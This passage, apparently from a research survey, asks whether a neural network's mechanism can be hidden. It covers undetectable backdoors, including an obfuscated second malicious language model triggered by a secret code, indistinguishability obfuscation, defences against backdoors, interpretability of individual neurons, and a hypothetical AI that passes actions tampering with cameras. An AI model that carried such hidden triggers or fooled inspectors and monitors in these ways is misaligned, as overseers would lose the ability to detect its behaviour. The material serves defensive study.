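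The theorem assumes a well-informed inspector, but someone looking for an unknown backdoor usually has no labelled examples of its triggers, and Kaneko acknowledges that having the weights doesn't supply them. A copy of the rule also doesn't explain how the original network carries it out. The result mainly limits who could do the hiding. It leaves open other ways of tampering with data, such as designing the training inputs themselves around the secret.

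### Image classifiers in practical use

Two papers from May 2026 try to extend these ideas to modern image classifiers, which have many trained layers. A proof is harder for such networks because nobody can write down the distribution of honestly trained weights, so it isn't clear what a backdoored network should be compared with.

Choudhary and colleagues compare the backdoored network with a copy of the original network with random noise added to its weights. They prove that telling the two apart is at least as hard as sparse PCA. They assume that the original network's predictions are confident enough that the noise doesn't change them. In their view, a fair detector has to accept the noisy copy, since it does the same job as the original and has no backdoor.

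Eggen and colleagues object that the noisy copy is not a naturally occurring network. An inspector might recognise the noise as unusual and reject both versions. The inspector would then sometimes reject a harmless network, but a cautious user might accept such mistakes.

The rest of Choudhary and colleagues' evidence is experimental. On nine combinations of network and dataset, three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12. The backdoored networks lost 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points of accuracy, which fits poorly with the theorem. If the noisy copies make the same predictions as the original, an inspector could tell some backdoored networks of these sizes from the copies just by measuring accuracy. The proof doesn't exclude this, because it concerns what happens as networks grow.

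Eggen and colleagues show that detecting their backdoor amounts to distinguishing two unknown distributions of weights. They conjecture, but do not prove, that this is infeasible in practice when the inspector has no clean network for comparison. They tested five defences on two common architectures, and none removed the backdoor without making the network unusable. The secret direction follows one that the network already uses to separate two classes of images, rather than being random as in the earlier constructions, so an inspector with examples of both classes could estimate it too. The conjecture therefore has less support than the theorems about random first layers.

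Choudhary and colleagues conclude that defenders should look for ways to disable backdoors without finding them. Vafa's lecture is mainly about the same approach.

### Is the network's mechanism hidden?

These theorems show that weights can contain a short, checkable fact that no efficient inspector can find. Anyone who has the key *s* to a cosine network can quickly confirm that ⟨*g*, *s*⟩ is close to a whole number plus a half for every neuron. As with CLWE samples, the key is short and easy to use, so the structure it reveals is already in the weights.

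However, the network doesn't use this structure to process ordinary inputs. Given an ordinary loan application, the backdoored network computes random cosines and adds them up with trained weights, just as an honest one does. An inspector who understands the honest network also understands this one, except for what happens when someone adds *s* to the input. The same neurons process inputs with and without *s* in the same way, so the inspector hasn't missed a component that detects the key. In Bogdanov and colleagues' setting, honest networks have similar keys, so a key isn't even a sign of a different mechanism.

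A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored network from an honest one trained without the secret. The hidden structure therefore can't make the network noticeably better at its ordinary task, because an inspector could detect the improvement by measuring performance. In principle, the backdoored network could still do the task by a different algorithm, with weights that no efficient test can distinguish from an honest network's, but none of these theorems constructs such a network.

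One could reply that a hidden response to rare inputs is the kind of mechanism safety researchers worry about. The model that constantly checks whether it could get away with murder also behaves normally until an unusual situation arises. Understanding the rest of the network does little to help an inspector rule out dangerous behaviour.

This is a good reason to take the theorems seriously, but the murderous model requires more computation inside the network than the white-box constructions do. It has to detect its opportunity without help and then compute what to do. In the white-box constructions, someone outside the network holds the key and adds it to the input, and the resulting reversed answer or collision needs no further computation inside the network. To hide a plan like the murderous model's, a trainer would have to make a running computation unreadable to someone who can watch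 every step.

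## Can any algorithm be rewritten so that its workings cannot be read?

Cryptographers call such rewriting obfuscation. An obfuscator turns a program into one that does the same thing without being much larger or slower, but that is ideally impossible to understand. Programmers have long tried to do this by hand, for instance by shuffling a game's logic so that players can't modify it. *Obfuscation* (Vitalik, 2026) compares these methods to the Caesar cipher because attackers regularly break them. A provably secure method would also work on neural networks, since they are programs too.

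### No obfuscator can hide everything

Suppose a company keeps a program on its server and lets customers send inputs and receive outputs. The customers learn only what they can work out from those outputs. An ideal obfuscator would let the company hand over the program itself without revealing any more than that. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010) calls this the "virtual black box" property. Anything someone can efficiently compute from the obfuscated program, they could also efficiently compute just by choosing inputs and seeing the outputs.

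Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no obfuscator achieves this for every program. Their proof starts with two random secret strings, α and β, which could have 128 bits each, and two programs:

- *C* returns β if its input is α, and returns zeros for every other input.
- *D* takes a program as its input, runs that program on α, and returns 1 if the result is β and 0 otherwise.

Someone who can only send inputs to these programs learns almost nothing. Even a trillion guesses have only about a 3 × 10⁻²⁷ chance of including α, and *D* returns 0 for any program written by someone who doesn't know the secrets, so they can't tell *C* from a program that always returns zeros.

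Someone who has the code of both programs can run *D* on *C*. *D* returns 1, but it would return 0 if *C* always returned zeros. Scrambling the code doesn't help, because the scrambled *C* must still turn α into β and the scrambled *D* must still check for this. The two programs can also be combined into one, with an extra input bit to choose between them.

The proof needs another step for circuits, which are fixed arrangements of logic gates and are closer to neural networks. A circuit accepts inputs of only one size, and the obfuscated *C* may be too large to feed into *D*. Barak and colleagues therefore changed *D* so that it helps people run *C* one gate at a time:

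1. *D* supplies the bits of α in encrypted form.
2. Given two encrypted bits and a type of logic gate, it returns the gate's output, also encrypted.
3. Given an encrypted copy of β, it reveals α.

Anyone with the code of *C* can follow its wiring, use *D* to compute each gate, and end up with an encrypted β, which they can exchange for α. Someone without the code can't do this because they can't see how the gates are connected.

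In a further version, anyone with any working copy of the program can reconstruct its original source code exactly. The result holds even if the obfuscator has unlimited time or its programs occasionally make mistakes. If factoring is hard, it also holds for circuits of fixed depth whose gates output 1 when enough of their inputs are 1, much as simple artificial neurons do.

So the workings of some programs can't be hidden. But this doesn't help someone inspecting an ordinary network, because the proof applies only to programs with a part designed to analyse the rest of their code, and an image classifier has no such part.

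### A weaker goal

Barak and colleagues also proposed indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), which their proof doesn't rule out. An obfuscator achieves iO if, for any two circuits of the same size that compute the same function, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

For example, the formulas "(*P* and *Q*) or (*Q* and *R*)" and "*Q* and (*P* or *R*)" always give the same answer. The second has one gate fewer, so we add a useless gate to make the sizes equal. Once an obfuscator has rewritten one of them, no efficient test can reveal which formula it started from. The obfuscator doesn't hide the answers themselves, so anyone can try all eight combinations of *P*, *Q* and *R* and discover that the answer is never yes unless *Q* is true.

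The result need not be hard to read, either. An obfuscator with unlimited time could go through all circuits of the given size in alphabetical order and return the first one with the right behaviour. This meets the definition perfectly, because both formulas lead to the same circuit, which therefore contains no trace of the original but might still be easy to read. If P equalled NP, the search would run in polynomial time, so iO would exist even though cryptography would be impossible. This is why theorems that use iO to hide something usually assume one-way functions as well.

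An equivalent definition makes it easier to see what iO does guarantee. Goldwasser and Rothblum (2007), in *On Best-Possible Obfuscation*, call an obfuscated program best possible if it reveals only what every other program of similar size with the same behaviour also reveals. They proved that an efficient obfuscator meets this definition exactly when it achieves iO. The proof that iO implies best-possible obfuscation is short. Suppose someone can efficiently extract a fact from the obfuscated version of program *A*. Given any equivalent program *B* of the same size, they can obfuscate *B* and apply the same method. Under iO, no efficient test can tell the two obfuscated programs apart, so the method must work equally well on both, and *B* also reveals the fact.

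If every program for a function reveals some fact, as with *C* and *D*, the obfuscated program therefore reveals it too. But the obfuscated program hides any fact that at least one program of the right size for that function hides, even if nobody knows what that program looks like.

For some simple kinds of program, the best possible obfuscation is also the smallest version of the program. Goldwasser and Rothblum consider ordered decision diagrams, which read their input once from left to right and branch at each bit. Every function has a unique smallest diagram, which a computer can find quickly by merging duplicate parts. Replacing a diagram with it removes every trace of how someone originally drew the diagram, and probably makes the diagram easier to understand.

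iO also can't stop an inspector with unlimited time. Goldwasser and Rothblum showed that if an efficient obfuscator were secure against tests with unlimited computing power, even for very simple formulas, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. This would be a surprise similar to P equalling NP.

### What iO depends on

In 2021, Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai constructed iO from four assumptions that cryptographers had already studied for other reasons. Two are learning with errors and a version of learning parity with noise that uses a large prime modulus instead of 2. The third is that pseudorandom generators exist in which each output bit depends on only a few bits of the seed. The fourth concerns elliptic curves with an extra operation called a pairing.

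A large quantum computer would break the last assumption, and the elliptic-curve weakness reported in December 2026 might affect it too, depending on which curves the weakness covers. In *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete*, Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) write that the main open question in the field is whether iO that resists quantum computers exists. They add that all current lattice-based candidates use new assumptions, many of which researchers have already broken.

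The problem with the lattice-based proposals is mostly the extra assumptions they make, not lattices themselves. *Lattice-Based Post-quantum iO from Circular Security with Random Opening Assumption*, by Hsieh, Jain and Lin, describes recent proposals that give the user of the program extra information about the secret and assume that learning with errors stays hard anyway. Attackers then found weaknesses in several of those assumptions.

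### What it costs

The early constructions made programs enormously larger. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) cites an analysis of one family in which a formula of size *s* grew to about *s*^10.92, later reduced to *s*⁵. For a formula of size 1,000, the size after rewriting fell from roughly 10³³ to 10¹⁵.

The obfuscation constructions with the best security proofs remain far too slow to run. *Obfuscation (Part II)* (Vitalik, 2026) puts their running time at more than the tenth power of the security parameter, which is usually at least 100. That is more than 10²⁰ steps, and the post says a realistic estimate is longer than the lifetime of the universe. It also describes Diamond iO, which is much faster but still infeasible and relies on less tested lattice assumptions. PSE, an Ethereum research team, is working on a practical version, and one of the 2026 goals in its roadmap,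 *Machina iO*, is to handle programs with inputs of at least 64 bits. By comparison, a 784-pixel image with 256 brightness levels has 6,272 bits.

Theorists have also made obfuscation easier to achieve by weakening the security guarantee. A standard security proof compares two programs one input at a time, and the number of inputs doubles with each extra bit, so the underlying assumptions have to be very strong. In 2022, Abhishek Jain and Zhengzhong Jin avoided this input-by-input comparison for pairs of programs with a short proof that they behave identically. Later work made the size of the obfuscated program grow only slightly faster than the sizes of the circuit and the proof. Jain and Jin's approach also covers programs that accept inputs of any length, but the known constructions needed iO that withstands attackers with much more than polynomial time. *How to use Polynomially-Hard iO*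 (Dujmovic, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) gave the first such construction for which iO only has to withstand polynomial-time attackers, along with other standard assumptions. All of these constructions still use iO for circuits.

### Obfuscating a neural network

A network can be turned into a circuit by rounding its numbers to a fixed number of bits and replacing each multiplication and addition with logic gates. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues) shows how to do this, obfuscate the circuit with indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), and turn the result back into a network with almost the same outputs as the original. The paper uses this procedure to hide backdoors.

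Their backdoored circuit contains a second program and a test for when to run it. The trainer picks a secret 128-bit seed, stretches it into 256 bits with a pseudorandom generator, and stores only the result, *t*, in the circuit. The second program runs when the input contains both a seed that produces *t* and a digital signature. The signature is required so that someone who sees one triggering input can't make others. For networks that process numbers, the seed goes into the least significant digits, where it barely changes the input.

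The circuits with and without a backdoor behave differently, so the definition of iO doesn't apply to them directly. Kalavasis and colleagues bridge the gap with an intermediate circuit:

1. Replace *t* with 256 truly random bits. If the generator is secure, no efficient inspector can notice the change.
2. There are only 2¹²⁸ seeds but 2²⁵⁶ possible values of *t*. The chance that any seed produces a random *t* is at most 2⁻¹²⁸, so the second program almost certainly never runs.
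3. The intermediate circuit now behaves exactly like the honest one, so iO makes their obfuscated versions indistinguishable.

This backdoor hides much more than the random-feature backdoors, in which the key only reversed an answer. The second program can be a complete malicious language model that stays inactive until a prompt contains a concealed code. An inspector could watch every step of the computation and still not be able to tell that the second model was there. But the trigger still has to come from someone with the key. If the malicious model responded to an ordinary situation, the inspector could test the network there and see what it did, because iO never hides behaviour.

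The proof compares the backdoored network with an honest one that has also been obfuscated. Kalavasis and colleagues justify this comparison by noting that companies may want to protect their algorithms and training data. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* objects that honest models then have to contain obfuscated circuits, which makes them inefficient and contrived. Honest models would also need padding to match the size of a network with a second model inside. An inspector who expected an ordinary trained network could reject both the honest and the backdoored networks on sight.

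Choudhary and colleagues add that iO remains impractical for this purpose. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes more than a thousand gates, so turning GPT-2-small into a circuit would require over 100 billion gates for each token, before obfuscation. So although the theorem shows that nothing about neural networks prevents this kind of hiding, nobody could build a network hidden this way today.

### A game between attacker and defender

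Inspectors might have an easier task if they only had to judge one input at a time. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this possibility as a game about functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a function *f* from some class and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks a trigger *x*\* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\* from the same class. It must give a different answer from *f* at the trigger, but may differ from *f* on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
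4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger. The defender sees the function's full description and has to say which case it is.

A class is defendable if the defender can win with high probability against every attacker.

The trigger has to be random because the attacker could otherwise pick two functions that differ at a single input and call either one the original. The attacker also has to choose *f* before seeing the trigger. Suppose each function in the class answers 1 at a single input and 0 everywhere else. If the attacker saw the trigger first, they could remove a backdoor instead of adding one, by choosing an *f* that answers 1 at the trigger and an *f*\* that answers 1 at some other random input. Whether given *f* or *f*\*, the defender would see a function that answers 1 at one input, together with an input where it almost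 certainly answers 0.

If the defender has unlimited time, how small ε must be depends on the class's VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "answer 1 if *x* is above some threshold" have a VC dimension of 1, because they can give a single number either label but can't give 1 to the smaller of two numbers and 0 to the larger. For neural networks, the VC dimension is similar to the number of parameters, according to ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*.

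Christiano and colleagues proved that a defender with unlimited time can win almost every game if and only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. The defender draws about 1/(5ε) random inputs, labels them with the given function, and learns a new function from these examples to predict the answer at the suspicious input. The defender repeats this with fresh inputs, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and raises the alarm if the result differs from the given function's output.

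The samples are small enough that most contain no input where the backdoor changed the answer. They must also be large enough to learn from, and the size needed for that depends on the VC dimension. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, each sample contains about 200,000 inputs, and the defender loses at most about 1.5% of games.

When ε is larger, the attacker's best strategy is to take a set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way, choose the labels at random, and then reverse the trigger's label. This limit is necessary because the reversed label doesn't stand out among labels that never followed a pattern.

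If an efficient algorithm can learn every function in a class from examples, a defender with limited time can use it in the same strategy, so the class is efficiently defendable. But some defences don't require learning.

A decision tree checks one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. Suppose a tree has 1,000 leaves and inputs are uniformly random. An input reaches a given leaf at depth *k* with probability 2^(−*k*), so fewer than one in 1,000 inputs go deeper than 20 bits. Suppose also that the backdoored tree differs from the original on at most one in 2⁵⁰ inputs. The two trees give different answers on every input that follows the trigger's path in both, so those two paths must check at least 50 bits in total. The path in the original is probably no longer than 20 bits, so the path in the backdoored tree is probably at least 30. The defender can therefore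 detect the trigger by running the backdoored tree once and checking how deep it goes.

Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence, because it uses the way the program computes its answer. They would like to find similar defences for other kinds of program, but an example by Thomas Read shows how easily a simple version can fail. Consider the formulas

*f* = *x*₄ and *x*₃

*f*\* = (((*x*₁ or (*x*₄ and *x*₂)) and *x*₂) or (*x*₄ and *x*₃)) and *x*₃

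They disagree only when the first three bits are 1 and *x*₄ is 0. The same design works for any number of bits and always leaves a single trigger. Every gate in *f*\* receives each combination of inputs at least one eighth of the time, so a defender can't find the trigger by looking for a gate that receives an unusual combination. But the backdoor uses no cryptography, and rewriting *f*\* as "(*x*₁ and *x*₂ and *x*₃) or (*x*₄ and *x*₃)" makes the trigger obvious, because in the longer versions the first bracket is almost never true on other inputs.

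If indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) and one-way functions exist, the class of all polynomial-size circuits is not efficiently defendable. The proof uses a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key. The key can be "punctured" at a chosen input, so that it still gives the right output for every other input but doesn't help anyone predict the output for that one.

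The attacker lets *f* be an obfuscated circuit containing the full key. After learning the trigger, they puncture the key at that input, write the opposite answer into the circuit, and obfuscate the result to get *f*\*. The defender can't tell *f* and *f*\* apart, which we can show using a third obfuscated circuit with the punctured key and the correct answer written in. It behaves exactly like *f*, so iO hides the difference between them. Changing the written-in answer to its opposite gives *f*\*, and the defender can't notice this change either, because they can't work out the correct answer from the punctured key.

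This result is stronger than a failure to find the trigger, because the defender already has the trigger and still can't do noticeably better than guessing. But the attacker has chosen a function whose correct answers nobody can predict without the key. If the defender could efficiently learn the network's task from examples, the voting strategy would still work, however well the attacker had obfuscated the network. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether shallow circuits, with a depth proportional to log *n*, are defendable. If discrete cube roots are hard to compute, learning such circuits is infeasible, and a defence would need another method. Christiano and colleagues also note that access to the original key would make the backdoor easy to detect.

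### Is obfuscation a change of coordinates?

A shuffle or rotation changes how the network's internal values are represented but keeps the same sequence of steps. Obfuscation replaces the whole computation, and the definition of indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) doesn't require the new steps to have any connection to the old ones. The obfuscator that searches for the alphabetically first circuit computing the same function discards the original algorithm, so no key could recover it.

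Practical proposals are less extreme. According to Vitalik, Diamond iO runs the computation on encrypted values and lets the user decrypt the result only if they carried out the steps correctly. Someone with the encryption key could presumably decrypt the intermediate values and follow the original algorithm. This resembles a relabelling with a secret key, except that many encrypted values stand for the same bit, so decrypting them loses information. The encryption would make swap tests difficult, since copying an encrypted value from one run into another would probably leave an output that nobody could decrypt.

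Limiting how much computation a relabelling can use is also much less useful here. A relabelling should take far less computation than the network, so that it can't perform the network's computation itself. But if obfuscation made a program 10²⁰ times slower, a relabelling could run the entire original algorithm and still use far less computation than the obfuscated program.

iO would still hide a mechanism in a strong sense. Suppose two networks of the same size give identical answers by different algorithms, and an inspector has an efficient way to show which algorithm is inside an obfuscated network. That would be a test for telling the two obfuscated networks apart, which iO rules out. The same argument covers a network and a rotated copy of itself. For these two there is even a short proof that they behave identically, because the rotation and its inverse cancel, so the restricted form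 of iO for such pairs would be enough.

A trainer who only wants to hide a change of coordinates doesn't need this much protection. A rotated or shuffled network runs as fast as before, but there is no proof that the change is hard to find, and inspectors can often undo it. *Obfuscation (Part III)* (Vitalik, 2026) describes local mixing, an approach between these extremes. It adds unnecessary gates to a circuit, shuffles them, and repeatedly replaces small groups of gates with different ones that do the same job. Local mixing is simpler than the lattice constructions, but its security doesn't follow from any standard hard problem. Its designers hope it will earn trust through repeated attacks and repairs, as hash functions did over about three decades, and that AI can shorten this process to a few years.

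## Would ordinary training produce hidden structure?

Unlike all the scrambles and obfuscation methods described so far, ordinary training has no designer. It relies on gradient descent, which calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the loss (the network's average error), then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. A mechanism can develop this way if an incomplete version already lowers the loss. In the modulo 113 network, for instance, one clock gives the right answer a slightly higher score even before the others exist. A partly correct cryptographic key usually doesn't lower the loss at all, so gradient descent has nothing to guide it towards the correct key.

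### A function with no partial credit

The standard example is the parity function. Each input is a list of *d* bits, written as +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of the bits at a secret set of positions *S*. If *S* contains positions 2, 3 and 5, the input (+1, −1, −1, +1, −1) has the answer −1. A network that multiplies only the bits at positions 2 and 3 is right on half of all inputs, because it is wrong whenever bit 5 is −1. Every other wrong set also gives 50% accuracy, so a set that is almost correct scores no better than random guessing.

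Another method, Gaussian elimination, learns parity easily. If we write 0 for +1 and 1 for −1, each example becomes a linear equation modulo 2 about which positions belong to *S*. Shoshani and Shamir (2025) note in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* that solving these equations finds *S* from a number of examples proportional to *d*. For 100 bits, a little over 100 examples are usually enough.

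Michael Kearns proved in 1998 that statistical-query algorithms, which receive only averages over the data, need exponentially many queries to learn parity functions. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives the intuition. Each query asks for the average of some function of the example and its label, and the reply may be off by a small error τ. The only part of this average that depends on *S* is the correlation between the parity function and a fixed function. Different parities have zero correlation with each other, so the squares of a fixed function's correlations with all 2^*d* parities add up to at most 1. A query can therefore have a correlation of τ or more with at most 1/τ² parities, and its reply need not distinguish among the rest.

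With 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ possible sets. Setting τ to one in a million already requires about a trillion examples, and each query then tests at most 10¹² sets, so finding *S* takes around 10¹⁸ queries.

Gradient descent also works with averages, but Shoshani and Shamir point out two gaps in applying the bound to it. The proof assumes that an adversary chooses the errors in the averages, and it shows only that every algorithm fails on some parity, not that any particular parity is hard. They closed both gaps for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, trained by gradient descent with a little random noise in each step. For any fixed parity on enough bits, this training makes almost no progress unless the number of steps grows exponentially with the size of *S*.

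The right weights exist, since a network with one more neuron than *S* has positions can compute the parity exactly. Training can't find them because the gradient carries too little information about the parity. Each neuron's gradient depends on how strongly the parity correlates with whether that neuron is active. For a neuron with random weights, the average square of this correlation is below 6e^(−|*S*|/4), where |*S*| is the number of positions. For 200 positions, a typical correlation is at most about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. The noise is much larger than this, so the weights change at random. For networks of ordinary size, the theorem applies only when *S* has roughly a thousand positions or more, but in experiments training fails on much smaller parities.

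### When gradient descent succeeds anyway

Gradient descent can learn a parity if the secret is small. If *S* contains 3 of 50 positions, there are only 19,600 possible sets. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) found that standard training learns such parities nearly as efficiently as any statistical-query algorithm can, which is not much better than trying every set. Training still worked when some labels were wrong. But an inspector could also find *S* by trying all 19,600 sets.

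Another, more general exception comes from *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020), which proved that gradient descent can imitate any efficient learning algorithm, including Gaussian elimination, if it uses one example at a time and starts from specially built weights. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021) gives a related construction. The starting network contains a circuit that runs the algorithm. The circuit's neurons stay on flat parts of their activation functions, where the gradient is zero, so training doesn't change them. The designer builds the rest of the network so that each gradient supplies the information about the data that the algorithm needs next.

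Averaging over many examples removes this ability. Abbe and Sandon show that after training with noise, the error rate is at least

1/2 − (*J*/σ) × (1/*m* + *C*)^(1/4).

Here *m* is the number of examples in each step, σ is the amount of noise, and *J* is the total size of the gradients the network would receive if its labels were random. *C* is the average squared correlation between two functions drawn from the class, which is 2^(−*d*) for parities. If *m* is large enough, the second term nearly vanishes and the network does little better than guessing. If *m* is 1, the bound is useless, so it does not rule out the exception.

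Nobody would start from such weights by accident. But a large model that has trained for months isn't a random network either, so theorems about random starting weights don't settle what it could learn from further training.

The parity example also shows only that gradient descent is bad at finding structures that are useless until they are complete. The structures it does find could still be hard to read, and researchers have to look inside trained networks to find out.

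### Do most neurons have one job?

For several years, most interpretability researchers thought individual neurons were the wrong units to study, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons represents each concept across many neurons, so that each neuron helps represent many concepts. On this view, an inspector would first have to find better coordinates, usually by training a sparse dictionary.

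In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that this was mostly a misreading. Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles", and estimates from preliminary audits of the open language model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons, even by its most generous measure.

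Much of the difference comes from what counts as one job. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call these unrelated, while Cammarata treats them as one job that grew. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on such choices and on how many weak activations one includes.

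Cammarata ran a more controlled comparison on InceptionV1, an older image model. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the model with newer architectural features, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were now easy to interpret. If that is right, the original neurons were hard to interpret because of a fixable problem with training, not because the model was too small.

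A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests similar claims on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few blocks of neurons called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote a short description of each neuron tested. Given the description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. Using the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching it off. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have unrelated jobs.

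Anthropic's study *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looks at what neurons do instead of what makes them fire. Each neuron adds one fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. The study translates these vectors into words with the J-lens, which averages the effects of small changes in a layer over many positions in text (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). The J-lens is one linear map per layer, so it can relabel the vectors but can't do much other computation.

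One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It responds to two unrelated subjects, but its output is the same for both. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and concluded that the outputs keep roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but most of them represent concepts related to that fact.

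These results fit the earlier paper *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as a trained dictionary does. This is evidence against hidden coordinates, because anyone inspecting the model already has the neuron coordinates.

### Objections to the neuron results

The sparsity figure from Goodfire comes from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeats the measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. An account of one token with 286,000 entries would be too long for anyone to read, even if every neuron were easy to describe.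 In two mixture-of-experts models, much of the apparent tidiness came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens. inneratom-ai hasn't yet run this check on Goodfire's model or tested the 90% estimate.

The choice of text matters too, because descriptions based on ordinary text may not hold in the unusual situations that safety researchers worry about most. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) calls for tests on gibberish, malicious prompts, glitch tokens (tokens that make a model behave strangely) and new patterns that a model has to learn from its prompt.

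Readable neurons also don't imply a readable residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that superposition would cause too much interference in the neurons but probably occurs in the residual stream, where there is more need for it.

### What the surveys leave out

A survey that explains 96–98% of poles doesn't show what the rest do. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons with two poles each, so the unexplained 2–4% is roughly 65,000 to 130,000 poles. The parity function on 200 bits needs 201 neurons. If a hidden mechanism used that many, a random sample of 1,000 neurons would include none of them almost nine times out of ten.

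Measures based on average loss can also miss rare mechanisms. If a mechanism matters for only one token in a million, deleting it hardly changes the average, so its activations could be among the 92.2% that seem dispensable.

The explained neurons could also be part of a mechanism that nobody understands. Each gate in an obfuscated circuit performs a simple operation such as "and", but the circuit as a whole is unreadable. The surveys are evidence against the idea that ordinary training scrambles most of a network's concepts across its neurons. They give much weaker evidence about rare mechanisms or about how thousands of readable neurons work together.

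### Structure that nobody selected

Gradient descent doesn't have to find a hidden structure that is there from the start. For example, ordinary random first layers also contain the collisions that Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa studied, but the network doesn't use them for its task.

Random starting weights also give the residual stream an arbitrary orientation, which has the same effect as a secret rotation. Inspectors can often recover the directions the network uses with the same statistical methods that undo a deliberate rotation.

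Harmful behaviour can also arise by chance. *Finding backdoors mechanistically is NP-hard* argues that ordinary training could coincidentally produce any backdoor that someone could insert by fine-tuning. It also proves that, in the worst case, it is hard to decide whether a network with one hidden layer can ever give an output above some threshold. The proof turns a 3-SAT puzzle into a network:

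1. For each variable *x*, four ReLU units together compute |*x*| minus twice the amount by which |*x*| exceeds 1. The result is at most 1, and it equals 1 only if *x* is +1 or −1, which stand for true and false.
2. For each constraint, one more unit subtracts 1 if the variables violate it.
3. The total therefore reaches the number of variables only if some assignment satisfies every constraint.

An efficient method that always found dangerous outputs would also solve 3-SAT efficiently. But this result relies on networks that someone has built from hard puzzles. According to the essay, the average case, which is closer to ordinary training, is conjectured to be easy.

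### Two reasons for passing the same test

A network might also give the same answer for two very different reasons, without anyone being able to tell which applies. In 2022, Paul Christiano of ARC described the closest example he knew, which comes from testing whether a number is prime.

To check whether a number *n* is prime, the Fermat test picks a random number *a* below *n* and checks whether *a*^*n* leaves remainder *a* when divided by *n*. Every prime passes, so 3⁷ leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7. Most composite numbers fail quickly. For example, 2¹⁵ leaves remainder 8 when divided by 15, instead of 2. But a few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every *a*.

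The smallest composite number *n* for which *aⁿ* equals *a* modulo *n* for every integer *a* is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. For any prime *p*, raising a number that *p* doesn't divide to the power *p* − 1 gives 1 modulo *p*. For the three factors of 561, these exponents are 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. So *a*⁵⁶⁰ is 1 modulo each factor that doesn't divide *a*, and multiplying by *a* gives *a*⁵⁶¹ = *a* modulo that factor. If a factor does divide *a*, both sides are 0. Since *a*⁵⁶¹ and *a* agree modulo 3, 11 and 17, they agree modulo 561. Primes have this property because they have no smaller factors, but 561 has it only because 2, 10 and 16 all happen to divide 560.

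Such coincidences are rare, with only 43 Carmichael numbers below a million compared with 78,498 primes. A network that learned the Fermat test would make so few mistakes on random numbers that gradient descent would do almost nothing to correct them. The mistakes matter when someone searches for numbers that pass. No prime above 3 is a multiple of 3, but a search for multiples of 3 above 3 that pass for every *a* returns 561.

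Christiano worries about an AI system that uses a predictor to search for actions after which cameras will show happy people. Some actions pass because people will be happy, and others because they tamper with the cameras. If the predictor resembled the Fermat test, it would pass both kinds of action without containing anything that distinguishes them.

The example fails as a counterexample because better tests exist. The Rabin–Miller test also looks at the numbers on the way to *a*^(*n* − 1). For *n* = 561 and *a* = 2, we start with 2³⁵ and keep squaring:

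| Power of 2 | 35 | 70 | 140 | 280 | 560 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Remainder modulo 561** | 263 | 166 | 67 | 1 | 1 |

The square of 67 is therefore 1 modulo 561. Modulo a prime, only 1 and −1 square to 1, so 561 can't be prime. In this case we also get its factors, because 67 + 1 = 68 is a multiple of 17 and 67 − 1 = 66 is a multiple of 33. A composite number fails this test for most choices of *a*, so a few random tries reliably separate primes from Carmichael numbers.

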